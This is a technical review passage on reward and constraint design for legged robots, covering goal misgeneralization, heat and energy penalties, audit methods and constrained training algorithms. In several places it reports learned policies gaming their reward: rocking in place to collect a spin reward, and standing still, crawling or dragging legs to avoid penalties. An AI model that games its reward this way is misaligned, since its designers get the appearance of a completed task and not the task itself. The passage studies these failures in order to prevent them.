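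Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But in a maze where the cheese always lay near one corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position was varied over quite a large area.

PPO trains a second network beside the policy, called the *critic*, which estimates the return from each state. Langosco and colleagues found that the two networks had learned different proxies, with the critic valuing the wall at the end of the level and the policy moving right. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it ran on through all 114 times, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. Only the policy goes onto a robot, so a critic that gives hot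 motors a low value doesn't prove that the robot avoids them.

Low cost could become a proxy in a similar way. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy that accompanies the reward throughout training and is easier to learn, for example because it gives more frequent feedback. Suppose a robot trains on nearly flat ground, where following the command never takes much torque. The policy could learn to walk only as fast as low torque allows, which would look the same as following the command until the robot reached a steep slope. A torque penalty makes this more likely because it rewards low torque at every step. On the slope, this robot would earn more training reward by following the command, whereas a robot whose reward favours slowing down or stopping would not. No experiment appears to have demonstrated such a proxy in a walking robot.

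### Situations too rare to affect training

Training can leave a wrong goal in place if few situations expose it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a simple version of this. If returns range from 0 to 1, and the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best return can therefore settle on that policy. In two of their three maze tasks, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended one, while in the third task 1% was enough to prevent this.

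The researchers compared this with training for the lowest worst-case *regret*, which is the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return in the same level. A separate program looks for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent more often. If the agent only goes to the corner, levels with cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the agent practises them more. In theory, a policy with close to the lowest worst-case regret also gets close to the best possible return on any mixture of the levels.

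Existing methods don't provide that guarantee. They usually handled rarer levels than ordinary training did, but most still failed when the levels were rare enough. One method estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved. In a task with keys and chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the estimates were poor and the method did worse than ordinary training.

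The approach also assumes the reward is correct in the unusual levels. It might teach a robot to climb a slope it had wrongly learned to avoid, but it would not fix a heat penalty that makes standing still the best policy.

### Why total reward can hide the problem

The cheapest check is to record every reward term separately. Two policies can earn the same total in different ways, as these invented figures show:

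| Policy | Velocity tracking | Heat penalty | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.95 | −0.25 | 0.70 |
| Cautious | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 |

*Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes a robot that was rewarded for spinning and earned the reward by rocking in place, without making any progress. The robot would have looked excellent on the spin reward alone, so designers also need to record a direct measure of the task, such as distance covered.

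Averages hide problems too. In the training program of Qian and colleagues, perhaps one episode in 130 started with every motor cool. Even if caution cut the robot's reward by a fifth in those episodes, the average would fall by only 0.15%. The designer should therefore sort the record by starting temperature, terrain and command. For walking, *Mind the Phase* (2026) similarly recommends tracking how often the robot is in each support condition, such as standing on both feet, and examining measurements of the network alongside reward, tracking error and smoothness.

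Such a record could also show whether Qian and colleagues' heat penalty applies when motors are cool. If the heat term stays at zero while a loaded robot with cool motors walks boldly, the penalty gives it no immediate incentive to walk cautiously.

The total reward would also help explain why Wan and colleagues' A1 robot stopped moving when they added a heat penalty on difficult terrain. Their graph shows the velocity-tracking reward falling. If the total rose at the same time, the robot was gaining reward by standing still. If the total fell too, the training itself was going wrong.

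### A value estimate for each term

A record of rewards shows what a robot has received, but not what it stood to gain from a different action. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, addressed this by training the critic to make a separate estimate for each reward term. For an action a in state s, the estimates add up to the usual one:

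Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Each Qᵢ is the expected discounted total of one term after that action. Suppose continuing to walk scores 60 for tracking and −30 for heat, while pausing scores 52 and −18. Pausing then has the higher total, 34 against 30, because of the heat term. If the heat term for pausing were −29, pausing would total only 23. The heat term would still be large, but it would hardly affect the choice because it would be nearly the same for both actions.

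The researchers therefore measure a term's *influence* by how steeply its weighted estimate changes with the action. They used this measure to study a simulated two-legged walker that tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling then had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the critic predicted almost no forward progress. When they started the fall penalty at a hundredth of its full weight and raised it during training, the walker made more progress early on. In one test of a trained walker, the fall penalty had the most influence when the robot nearly fell into a pit, and again when it got stuck and stood still.

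Comparing each estimate with the reward that follows can also reveal information missing from the observations. In a simulated spacecraft, the reward for landing arrived many steps after touchdown, and the observations didn't change during the wait. The estimate of the landing reward stayed flat until the researchers added a timer to the observations. A critic that doesn't receive motor temperatures would probably predict a heat penalty just as badly.

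The estimates describe only the current policy, so, as MacGlashan and colleagues note, changing a weight in the sum does not show what the robot would do after training with that weight. Their influence measure also needs estimates for individual actions, which the critic in PPO normally doesn't provide.

Designers can use a simulator to examine a trained policy without retraining it. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulate what follows a trained agent's action and add up each reward term at each future step. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) instead train a network to predict such step-by-step outcomes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a comparison of two robot speeds across four types of reward, which resembles a choice between cautious and bold walking.

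Separate estimates can improve learning as well. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that a method with a single critic could not maintain a stable success rate on a real robot within a limited training budget. The researchers attributed the instability to the critic and split it into one part for the task and another for grasping.

### Changing the penalty and training again

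Training with several penalty weights shows how much performance the robot loses as the penalty grows. A gradual tradeoff, like the Solo12 robot's between power and accuracy, suggests that the penalty is changing which policy is best. A sudden switch to standing still could have the same cause, or training could be stuck in a local optimum. The designer can check by restarting training from a policy that already walks.

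Ségas and colleagues trained their Go2 five times at each of three heat-penalty weights and tested five saved versions from each run. At a weight of 0.1, average tracking errors stayed within the ordinary policy's usual variation, and the robot ended up closer to its target position on uphill slopes. At 0.2, its position error on those slopes was 20% lower than the ordinary policy's, but its velocity errors on stairs were higher. Measuring only position or only velocity would have missed one of these effects.

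Their comparison with the ordinary policy doesn't isolate the effect of the heat penalty, because they also removed three other reward terms that they considered redundant. One of these set the height of the body, which matters because the robot's new posture is part of the result. The comparison between the three weights isolates the penalty's effect better.

Training without the penalty is the most direct control, but a cautious robot might stay cautious if the designer removes the penalty and continues training the same policy. Brown and Young saw this kind of persistence in 96 agents that they trained to seek one object in a maze and then another. Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. The designer should therefore also train a new policy from scratch, with the same terrain, loads and starting temperatures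 but no heat penalty.

### Changing one reading

If a policy receives motor temperatures as input, a designer can test it by changing only those readings. The designer starts a simulated robot twice from the same position and speed, once with a reading of 40 °C for every motor and once with 58 °C. Any difference in its movements must come from the readings. Qian and colleagues' policy also receives a summary of the previous six observations, so the test has to change those too.

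On a real robot, designers can feed the policy a false temperature reading to separate its response to the reading from the physical effects of heat on the motor. This test does not apply to the Go2 policy of Ségas and colleagues, which has no temperature input.

A program can respond to a reading without using it well. In *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, Li (2026) examined programs that adjust the commands to an already trained walking policy. When a simulated Go2 was replayed from identical states, choosing the best of three speed settings each time, with hindsight, would have saved 5.2% of its mechanical work. A learned program captured little of that benefit, saving only 0.55% compared with issuing the same mix of settings at random.

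The same comparison would work for heat. The designer could give each robot the temperature readings of another robot and see whether its motors get hotter or its tracking gets worse. If neither changes, the policy's caution doesn't depend usefully on the robot's own temperature. Li's procedure can also return "abstain" when the evidence is too weak to decide, which is a sensible option for any such audit.

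### Making the cost and the task conflict

To test whether keeping the motors cool is a learned goal or just a result of the usual gait, the designer can add an off-centre load that makes that gait overheat the motors and see whether the policy changes it.

To find out whether the robot is too cautious, the designer needs a different test, such as a short, steep slope with every motor cool. Climbing it takes high torque for a few seconds but doesn't bring any motor near its temperature limit, so a policy that avoids the slope is protecting the motors from harmless effort. The designer also needs another policy that does climb the slope, to show that the robot is able to.

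The way a robot fails is informative too. Wan and colleagues sorted each trial on stairs and slopes into one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Crossed the terrain | No failure, though the robot may have been slow |
| Stuck | Standing still earns more, or training never found a way across |
| Drifted off course | The robot avoids the effort, or steers badly |
| Fell or hit the terrain | Lack of skill, or a cautious posture that is unstable there |
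| Overheated | The policy does not limit heat enough |

A robot that gets stuck early can no longer fall or overheat, so a lower rate of overheating may mean only that more robots got stuck. Designers should therefore also record how far each robot got and how hot its motors were. Mild caution may not show up in success rates either. When the motors started at 50 °C, Wan and colleagues' robots took about 7.1 seconds to cross with the residual policy, compared with 6.7 seconds with the original one.

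Most of the evidence comes from such tests, because no public incident report appears to link a robot's failure to a penalty on energy use, motor strain or sensor limits in its training.

### What interpretation tools can miss

Looking inside a network can suggest which of these tests to run. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the policy was a small, readable decision tree. It consistently solved its training maze, but the tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. A policy that coordinates twelve joints is unlikely to fit into a tree that anyone can read.

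For ordinary networks, researchers often use *saliency maps*, which highlight the inputs that most affect the output. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied them to networks trained to predict the reward in simple games. In one game, an agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The map suggested that the network used only the image after each move, so the researchers guessed that it predicted a reward whenever no goal block was visible. They tested this by deleting the block from an image, and the network wrongly predicted a reward of nearly 1.

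This fault did little harm to the agents, though it looks serious. In a new version of the game with two goal blocks, the network's predictions changed substantially. Agents trained on those predictions still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. Interpretation tools treat all changes in output as equally important, but only some changes affect which policy is best. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their tools can miss faults and give engineers a false sense of security.

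A heat penalty is a formula that designers can read directly, so they don't need such tools for it, though they might for the critic and the policy. A saliency map could show that a walking policy is sensitive to temperature, but designers would still need the tests above to tell whether that sensitivity makes the robot too cautious.

### An audit of a heat-trained robot

Suppose a designer suspects that an A1 trained with a heat penalty is too cautious when its motors are cool. To find the cause, the designer trains five kinds of policy, each several times, on the same mixture of flat ground, slopes and stairs:

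- **Heat-trained:** the suspect policy, trained with the full reward.
- **Control:** trained from scratch without the heat penalty.
- **Bold start:** begins as the control, then trains with the full reward.
- **Cool practice:** begins as the heat-trained policy, then trains with the full reward, and half its episodes start with every motor cool.
- **Harmless falls:** trained like the control, but after a fall the simulator puts the robot back on its feet and the episode continues without a penalty.

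The last policy is included because caution may come from the danger of falling. In Qian and colleagues' reward, a fall carries a penalty of 200 and can forfeit another 180 units of tracking reward. Their simulated motors could start at 70 °C, above the heat penalty's 60 °C threshold, and the paper describes no simulated shutdown from overheating. Protecting task performance could therefore explain caution about falling, but probably not about heat.

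The audit then proceeds in four steps:

1. Run the heat-trained policy and the control from identical states with all motors at 40 °C. This is within the A1's training range. Add up every term of the full training reward, with the training discount factor.
2. Compare the bold-start and heat-trained policies in the same way, but under the usual mixture of training conditions.
3. Repeat the test at 40 °C with the cool-practice and harmless-falls policies.
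4. Change the temperature readings alone, then sort the failures on slopes and stairs by type.

The first three steps separate the four explanations of a cautious robot:

| Explanation | Full reward with cool motors | Bold start | Cool practice | No heat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty changed the best policy | Heat-trained scores higher | Becomes cautious | Still cautious | Bold |
| Training got stuck | Control scores higher | Stays bold and scores higher overall | Probably still cautious | Bold |
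| Caution spread from hot motors | Control scores higher | Scores about the same overall | Becomes bolder | Bold |
| Caution protects the task | Little difference | Stays cautious | Still cautious | Cautious, but bolder if falls are harmless |

The hardest explanations to tell apart are that training got stuck and that caution spread from hot motors, because the control scores higher with cool motors in both cases. The bold-start policy helps distinguish them. If training got stuck, a better policy exists for the ordinary training conditions, and a bold start may find it. If caution spread from hot motors, the heat-trained policy may already do well in those conditions and lose reward only in the rare episodes that start cool. If practice with cool motors doesn't make the robot bolder, the designer should repeat it from scratch, since early habits can persist.

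A high score for the heat-trained policy in the first step shows only that it beats the control, not that it is the best policy. The designer can check further without more training by combining the two policies, using the control while every motor is below 50 °C and the heat-trained policy otherwise. If the combination scores higher than the heat-trained policy, that policy's caution with cool motors is not optimal.

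More than one explanation can be true. For example, the penalty might favour a little caution when motors are cool, and habits learned when motors were hot might add more. Repeating each test also matters. If 10% of 300 trials fail, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, and those trials don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

### What the simulator leaves out

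All of this assumes that the simulator contains the situations that matter. Qian and colleagues trained on slopes of at most 2% in episodes of 20 seconds, so no simulated robot climbed a steep hill or walked long enough to heat up from cold. Testing in the same simulator with the same settings would not show how the policy behaves in those situations.

The simulated physics can also be wrong. Ségas and colleagues used measurements from a real Go2 with a 5 kg load to predict how hot its motors would eventually get. The prediction for the hottest motor was 4.6 °C above the simulation's average, compared with 0.8 °C without a load. The error with a load is about as large as the effect of raising the penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.3, so designers could not reliably choose between those weights for a loaded robot using simulation alone.

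General measures of accuracy may not reveal such problems. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studied 101 simulators, each a neural network trained to predict the next state of an ANYmal D robot. The simulators' accuracy did not predict how well robots walked, but running an existing walking policy in each simulator ranked the simulators well. The study covered one gait on flat ground and used no real robot.

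The designer should therefore repeat the most informative comparison on the real robot. They can run the heat-trained policy and the control in turn on the same short slope, first with cool motors and then after a long walk. If the heat-trained policy is slower than the control even when the motors are cool, its caution is not a product of the simulator.

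## Do constraints and other training methods avoid the side effects?

A penalty weight sets how much physical demands such as energy use or motor strain count against success at the task, and the designer has to choose it before seeing how the robot will respond. Other training methods let the designer set a limit instead, or put the task ahead of the penalty. These methods have kept some robots from standing still to avoid the penalty and saved designers much of the tuning, but limits can make a robot too cautious.

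### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises one quantity while holding others within stated limits. For example, a designer might ask for the best velocity tracking possible on an average of 160 watts. The usual approach, the *Lagrangian* method, combines the task and the limit into one score:

score = task reward − λ · (power − budget)

Here λ is the *multiplier*. It acts as a penalty weight, but the training program keeps changing it:

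new λ = max(0, λ + step size · (power − budget))

The multiplier rises while the robot exceeds its budget and falls while the robot stays below it. (*ECO*, the paper on the small humanoid BRUCE, prints this update with a minus sign, which would make power cheaper for a robot that uses too much. The sign is correct in the paper's formula for the score, so this is a misprint.)

Suppose a robot has two gaits. A brisk gait earns a tracking reward of 1.00 and draws 200 watts, while an easy gait earns 0.95 and draws 150. The budget is 160 watts and the step size is 0.00002. The budget lowers both scores equally, so the table leaves it out of them:

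| Update | λ | Brisk gait | Easy gait | Better gait | Power | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Brisk | 40 W over | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.84 | 0.83 | Brisk | 40 W over | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.68 | 0.71 | Easy | 10 W under | 0.0014 |

The multiplier then gradually falls below 0.001, the brisk gait becomes better again, and the cycle repeats. The robot meets its budget on average by using the brisk gait a fifth of the time. A real policy can usually settle on a gait in between, but these swings are a known weakness of the method.

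A fixed penalty weight of 0.001 would also make the two gaits equally good. The Lagrangian method therefore still uses a penalty, but searches for the weight automatically.

Adjusting the multiplier doesn't help when the limit is impossible to meet. If the budget were 40 watts and even standing still took 50, the multiplier would never stop rising. With a tracking reward of 0.02 for standing, the robot would do best to stand still once the multiplier passed 0.0093.

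### An energy budget or a minimum speed

The designer can also reverse the problem and minimise energy subject to a minimum level of task performance. The multiplier then applies to the task instead of the power. Both versions can lead to the same policy, but when walking becomes harder, a robot with an energy limit has to give up some of the task, whereas a robot with a minimum speed has to use more energy. The minimum speed is the better choice if the robot tends to stand still.

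Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, tested this on a simulated Minitaur, a small quadruped with eight motors, walking over rough ground. The reward was forward speed, and the penalty was motor power plus an extra amount when the legs hit the body. With a fixed penalty weight and no upper limit on the speed reward, the robot never learned a moderate pace. It stood still at a weight of 0.003 per watt and ran at about 1.25 metres per second at 0.001 or less.

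The researchers then stopped the reward from rising above a target speed, which helped the fixed weights somewhat. These are the average speeds and power for three of the targets:

| Training | Target 0.1 m/s | Target 0.3 m/s | Target 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.003 | 0 m/s, 36 W | 0 m/s, 50 W | 0 m/s, 61 W |
| Weight 0.001 | 0.09 m/s, 104 W | 0.36 m/s, 155 W | 0.63 m/s, 251 W |
| Weight 0.0003 | 0.17 m/s, 112 W | 0.46 m/s, 213 W | 0.63 m/s, 333 W |
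| Weight 0.0001 | 0.20 m/s, 245 W | 0.54 m/s, 430 W | 0.76 m/s, 808 W |
| Minimum speed | 0.11 m/s, 127 W | 0.34 m/s, 90 W | 0.55 m/s, 143 W |

With a minimum speed, the robot stayed close to every target speed. At 0.5 metres per second, it used 43% less power than with the best fixed weight. At the slowest target, the robot used less power with a fixed weight of 0.001 than with a minimum speed, but it walked slightly too slowly.

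The same figures suggest that the robots that stood still were probably stuck in a local optimum. With no upper limit on the speed reward, standing at a penalty weight of 0.003 scored about −0.16 per step. Walking at 0.55 metres per second on 143 watts would have scored about 0.12, if the weight applied to power in watts as reported. The constrained method starts with its multiplier at the maximum, so speed makes up nearly all of the objective until the robot can walk. Phasing in a fixed penalty, as Aractingi and colleagues did with the Solo12, might have had a similar effect, but the comparison did not include this.

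A single multiplier made the Minitaur swing between walking too slowly and too fast during training. Bohez and colleagues reduced the swings by training a network to choose a separate multiplier for each state. They also trained one policy for all target speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. It met its targets, but at the top speed it used 361 watts, while the policy trained only for that speed used 143.

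A constraint that sets a minimum reward gives the robot no reason to exceed it. On a simulated humanoid walking task, one policy was required to earn an average reward of at least 0.9 out of 1. Late in each episode, it earned 0.90, while a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward earned 0.99. The constrained policy used 27% less control effort than the other policy, partly by walking more slowly.

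The method also works for a sensor's limits. A real Sawyer robot arm had to move a cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. In training, the arm learned to keep the cube in view before it learned to reach the target. It then followed the edges of obstacles and turned its wrist to keep the cube in the camera's view. Visibility above 95% brought no further benefit, so it did not compete with reaching the target.

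### A humanoid with an energy budget

*ECO* takes the opposite approach and gives BRUCE, which is 70 centimetres tall, an energy budget. For walking at 0.1 metres per second, the limit was 60 joules over a 24-second episode, or 2.5 watts. A second limit kept the left and right legs moving symmetrically. The researchers compared the result with PPO trained on an energy penalty and with a conventional controller that plans the robot's steps. Each controller made ten 10-second runs on the real robot, and the researchers chose runs with similar speeds:

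| Controller | Speed | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.124 m/s | 9.1 W |
| PPO with an energy penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.9 W |
| Energy limit | 0.122 m/s | 1.7 W |

The robot trained with the limit walked with straighter knees and less body movement. It saved energy and, in simulation, still withstood pushes about as well as the PPO robot. Low weights on the PPO penalty barely reduced energy use, and high ones made the robot fall often.

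The designer still has to tune the energy limit. PPO used about 100 joules per episode, so the researchers tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules. The 60-joule limit gave the best balance between saving energy and staying upright. Each search took around four hours. However, a limit in joules is easier to choose than a penalty weight because the designer can start from the energy the robot already uses.

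### Many limits at once

Designers can replace other penalties with limits. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) trained seven simulated legged robots, from an 11-kilogram quadruped to the humanoid Atlas, with eleven limits and only three reward terms. One limit allows joint torques to exceed the motors' range at most 2.5% of the time. Another restricts how fast the feet slide along the ground.

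Their method uses a *barrier* instead of a multiplier. For each limit, it adds this term to the score:

log(limit − cost) / t

The term falls more steeply as the cost approaches the limit. With t = 100, its slope is 0.01 when the cost is one unit below the limit and 1 when it is a hundredth of a unit below. A robot well within its limits therefore has little reason to be cautious.

In 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real quadruped Raibo stayed well within its limits for joint position, speed and torque. In simulation, setting the barrier parameter t to 10 made the barrier act further from the limits, so the robot kept wide margins but followed its commands less well. With t = 1,000, the robot exceeded some of the limits.

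Kim and colleagues kept torque as an ordinary penalty in the reward. Its weight was the only one they had to retune for each robot, and it varied thirtyfold, even before an adjustment for the robot's mass. Their constraints simplified most of the reward design, but the weighted torque penalty still determined the trade-off between effort and tracking.

More limits can also make learning harder. When *ECO* added limits on self-collision, foot sliding and foot height to the original two, BRUCE's episodes became much shorter, and none of the three methods tested met the self-collision limit. The paper suggests that a humanoid has fewer gaits that satisfy every limit than a quadruped does, because a humanoid balances on a smaller area.

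### A chance of losing future reward

A simpler way to enforce limits is to take away some of the robot's future reward when it breaks one. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, call this "constraints as terminations". The chance of losing all future reward is

δ = p · (size of violation ÷ largest recent violation)

where p is the highest chance allowed for that limit. If the robot breaks several limits at once, the largest δ applies. In practice, the program multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ.

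Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres, the largest recent violation is 2 newton-metres, and p is 0.25. A torque of 4 newton-metres exceeds the limit by 1, which gives a δ of 0.125. For a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, one such violation reduces the return from 100 to 87.5. Exceeding the limit by the same amount at every step would reduce it to about 6.5.

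The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, so training still produces data on how to get back within the limit. Rewards must not be negative, for the same reason as with other terminations.

The researchers trained a simulated Solo-12 quadruped on flat ground with more than 60 limits, and compared their method with harder enforcement and with a penalty-based constrained method:

| Enforcement | Task reward | Time over the torque limit |
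|---|---|---|
| Any violation removes all future reward | 0 | Did not learn |
| δ can reach 1 for every limit | 0 | Did not learn |
| Penalty-based constrained method | 593 | 8% |
| δ can reach 1 for a few limits, less for the rest | 683 | 0.5% |

An untrained robot breaks at least one limit at almost every step, so under the strictest rule it never receives a reward that could teach it to walk. The successful version used its strictest enforcement only for knee or body collisions and foot forces above 50 newtons.

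Milder enforcement can still teach a robot to avoid a task. Chane-Sane and colleagues tested two versions on a real Solo-12, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. One version rewarded velocity tracking, and the other treated accurate tracking as another limit:

| Obstacle | Tracking as a reward | Tracking as a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, facing forwards | 100% | 97.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 85% |
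| Slope | 97.5% | 95% |
| High platform | 77.5% | 85% |

The robot rewarded for tracking commands often stood still instead of climbing the stairs sideways, where its scan showed less of the ground ahead. Standing still let it stay within its torque and contact limits. When tracking was also a limit, standing still under a command to move violated that limit and no longer protected the robot's future reward. The robot trained this way climbed more often, but it exceeded its torque limit 1.7% of the time across all obstacles, compared with 0.5% for the robot rewarded for tracking.

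The researchers enforced limits on posture and gait only on flat ground. When they enforced them everywhere, average success fell to 34%, partly because the robot has to tilt its body to climb. So a limit that suits one situation can keep the robot from doing its task in another.

### Putting the task first

Some methods rank the task above energy, so the designer doesn't have to choose a budget or a minimum speed. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues use extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO) in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*. EIPO searches for the policy that uses the least energy among those with the best possible task reward. Since the best possible reward is unknown, the program trains a second policy on the task alone and uses its return as the minimum for the main policy. If the main policy falls below this minimum, the program gives the task more weight.

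The researchers trained a simulated Go1 quadruped and compared EIPO with PPO at nine energy weights, including zero. On flat ground, EIPO followed commands better than PPO at every weight. At low speeds it used more energy than PPO with a tuned penalty, and at higher speeds it used about the same. On ground with bumps of up to 15 centimetres, EIPO used less energy than tuned PPO and followed commands better above 0.4 metres per second.

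EIPO's largest advantage came when the task was to run as fast as possible:

| Training | Peak speed in simulation |
|---|---|
| EIPO | 2.86 m/s |
| PPO, no energy penalty | 2.12 m/s |
| PPO, eight penalty weights | 1.37–1.64 m/s |

On the real robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating, while a PPO policy reached 1.5. The researchers did not run the fastest PPO policy because it was trained without a penalty, and they considered such policies unsafe to run on the robot.

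PPO without an energy penalty was trained only to run fast, so an energy trade-off can't explain why it was slower than EIPO. Its training must have stopped short of the best policy. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that changing the energy weight during training helped EIPO do better. But PPO's result also shows a weakness in EIPO, which gets its minimum speed from a policy trained on the task alone. If that policy gets stuck at a low speed, the main policy can save energy by running slowly too.

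Ranking the task first does not remove the incentive to end an episode early either, so the researchers had to add a staying-up bonus of 200 per step to the energy term.

### Removing the conflict from each update

*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* puts the task first in every training update, using a method called PEGrad. At each update, the program calculates the change to the network that would improve the task fastest, t, and the change that would save energy fastest, e. It then removes the part of e that lies along t:

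energy change to keep = e − (e·t / t·t) t

Suppose a network has only two adjustable numbers, the task change t is (1, 0), and the energy change e is (−0.6, 0.8). The first part of e would undo some of the task improvement, so the program keeps only (0, 0.8). The combined update is (1, 0.8), which includes the whole task improvement. If e were (0.6, 0.8), the program would remove the 0.6 as well, even though it would help the task. The program also shrinks the energy change if it is larger than the task change.

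This protects the task only approximately, because the calculation is exact only for very small updates. The researchers also tried a version that removed the shared part only when the two changes conflicted. On four humanoid tasks, that version earned almost no task reward, and the robot fell over while barely using its motors. The researchers suspect the energy changes were too large, since this version did not shrink them.

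Across ten simulated tasks with a quadruped, a dog and a humanoid, PEGrad reduced energy use, measured as total joint torque, by an average of 64% compared with ordinary training, with similar task performance. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 worked for the dog's walking task but made it crawl when it was supposed to run, whereas PEGrad needed no change between tasks.

The researchers also measured the battery current of a real Go2. The walking test covered 3.7 metres at a commanded 0.5 metres per second:

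| Controller | Current, standing | Current, walking |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 4.03 A | 6.46 A |
| PPO with a tuned penalty | 2.39 A | 7.04 A |
| PPO with PEGrad | 2.53 A | 5.65 A |

(The paper gives these figures in milliamps, which would be far too little to power the robot.)

A robot trained with PEGrad used 20% less current when walking than one trained with the tuned penalty, but slightly more when standing. The training method may not explain the whole difference, because the tuned penalty applied to squared torque, while PEGrad minimised absolute torque. With PPO and no penalty, the robot made large jumps and could not complete the walk.

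PEGrad protects only what the task reward measures. In earlier training runs, one simulated robot raised its body as high as it could to reduce torque, then took short, rapid steps to keep up its speed. Another walked on two legs and dragged the other two. The researchers used recordings of the manufacturer's gait to encourage more natural movement.

### Starting with loose limits

Robots learn to work within strict limits most easily once they can already do the task. *Learning to Locomote* describes an experiment by Abdolhosseini in which simulated robots trained with between 0.6 and 1.6 times their usual maximum torque. Robots with less torque got stuck more often, and below a certain level they never learned to walk. But high torque limits tend to produce unnatural movement, so the paper proposes starting with high limits and gradually lowering them, though it does not test the idea.

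Other researchers have used similar schedules. Chane-Sane and colleagues raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most of their limits. Kim and colleagues changed the limit itself. When a policy breaks a limit, their program temporarily sets a new one just above the policy's current cost. For example, if the final limit is 0.10 and the current cost is 0.50, the temporary limit is 0.502. The temporary limit falls as the cost falls, until the policy reaches 0.10.

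A gradual schedule can prevent training from getting stuck, but it does not change which policy is best under the final reward and limits. If the final penalty makes standing still optimal, the schedule only delays the problem.

### Problems that limits do not solve

An energy budget does not reward a robot for using less energy than the budget allows. In the example of the two gaits, with a budget of 250 watts, the multiplier would fall to zero and the robot would use the brisk gait, even though the easy gait would use 25% less power for only 5% less tracking reward. BRUCE used less than its budget in tests, but the limit did not reward the extra saving.

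A limit on average power may not protect the hottest motor. The Go2-W's foot-lifting gait, for instance, kept its hip motors cool even though total squared torque rose. A robot can meet a limit on total energy per episode by falling early, so the task reward has to make staying upright worthwhile.

None of these experiments limited motor temperature. Such a limit would not penalise a cool motor, so it might avoid the caution that Qian and colleagues saw in their heat-trained A1. But training would still have to link overheating to effort from minutes earlier. Bohez and colleagues' separate multipliers might help, since they could be high for hot motors and close to zero for cool ones. Wan and colleagues' residual policy is meant to achieve the same result with a second network.

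A limit on impact could also teach a robot hand to avoid contact. Its first attempts would be rough, which would raise the multiplier, and the hand could satisfy the limit by staying away from the block. The designer would still need to add an incentive to touch the block, such as Huang and colleagues' reward for curiosity about impacts or a required rate of success.

### When a weighted penalty is enough

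Well-chosen penalty weights can produce as good a policy as limits. Kim and colleagues compared their method, which uses limits, with a reward of twelve tuned terms on the simulated Raibo. With the same form of tracking reward, the two policies had nearly the same tracking error (0.367 with limits and 0.359 without), and the policy with limits used about 4% less torque. But when the researchers applied both set-ups to ANYmal C, a robot twice as heavy, without retuning them, the policy with limits still followed commands well, while the other did much worse.

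Weighted penalties are also simpler to train with. EIPO needs a second policy, PEGrad needs an extra calculation at each update, and Lagrangian training can swing between extremes. A penalty keeps rewarding savings at every level of energy use, which is useful when the designer wants the longest possible battery life and has no particular energy budget.

Some comparisons also make penalties look worse than necessary. Bohez and colleagues used four fixed weights at full strength from the start, and Mahankali and colleagues also kept each weight constant. Neither study included phasing in or delaying the penalty, although those approaches worked for the Solo12 and the Go2.

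A designer can combine limits and penalties, as Kim and colleagues did. Limits suit quantities with a real threshold, such as a joint's range or a motor's maximum torque, while a penalty suits energy, where using less is always better. If the robot then stands still even though it can walk, setting a minimum speed addresses the problem more directly than retuning the penalty.
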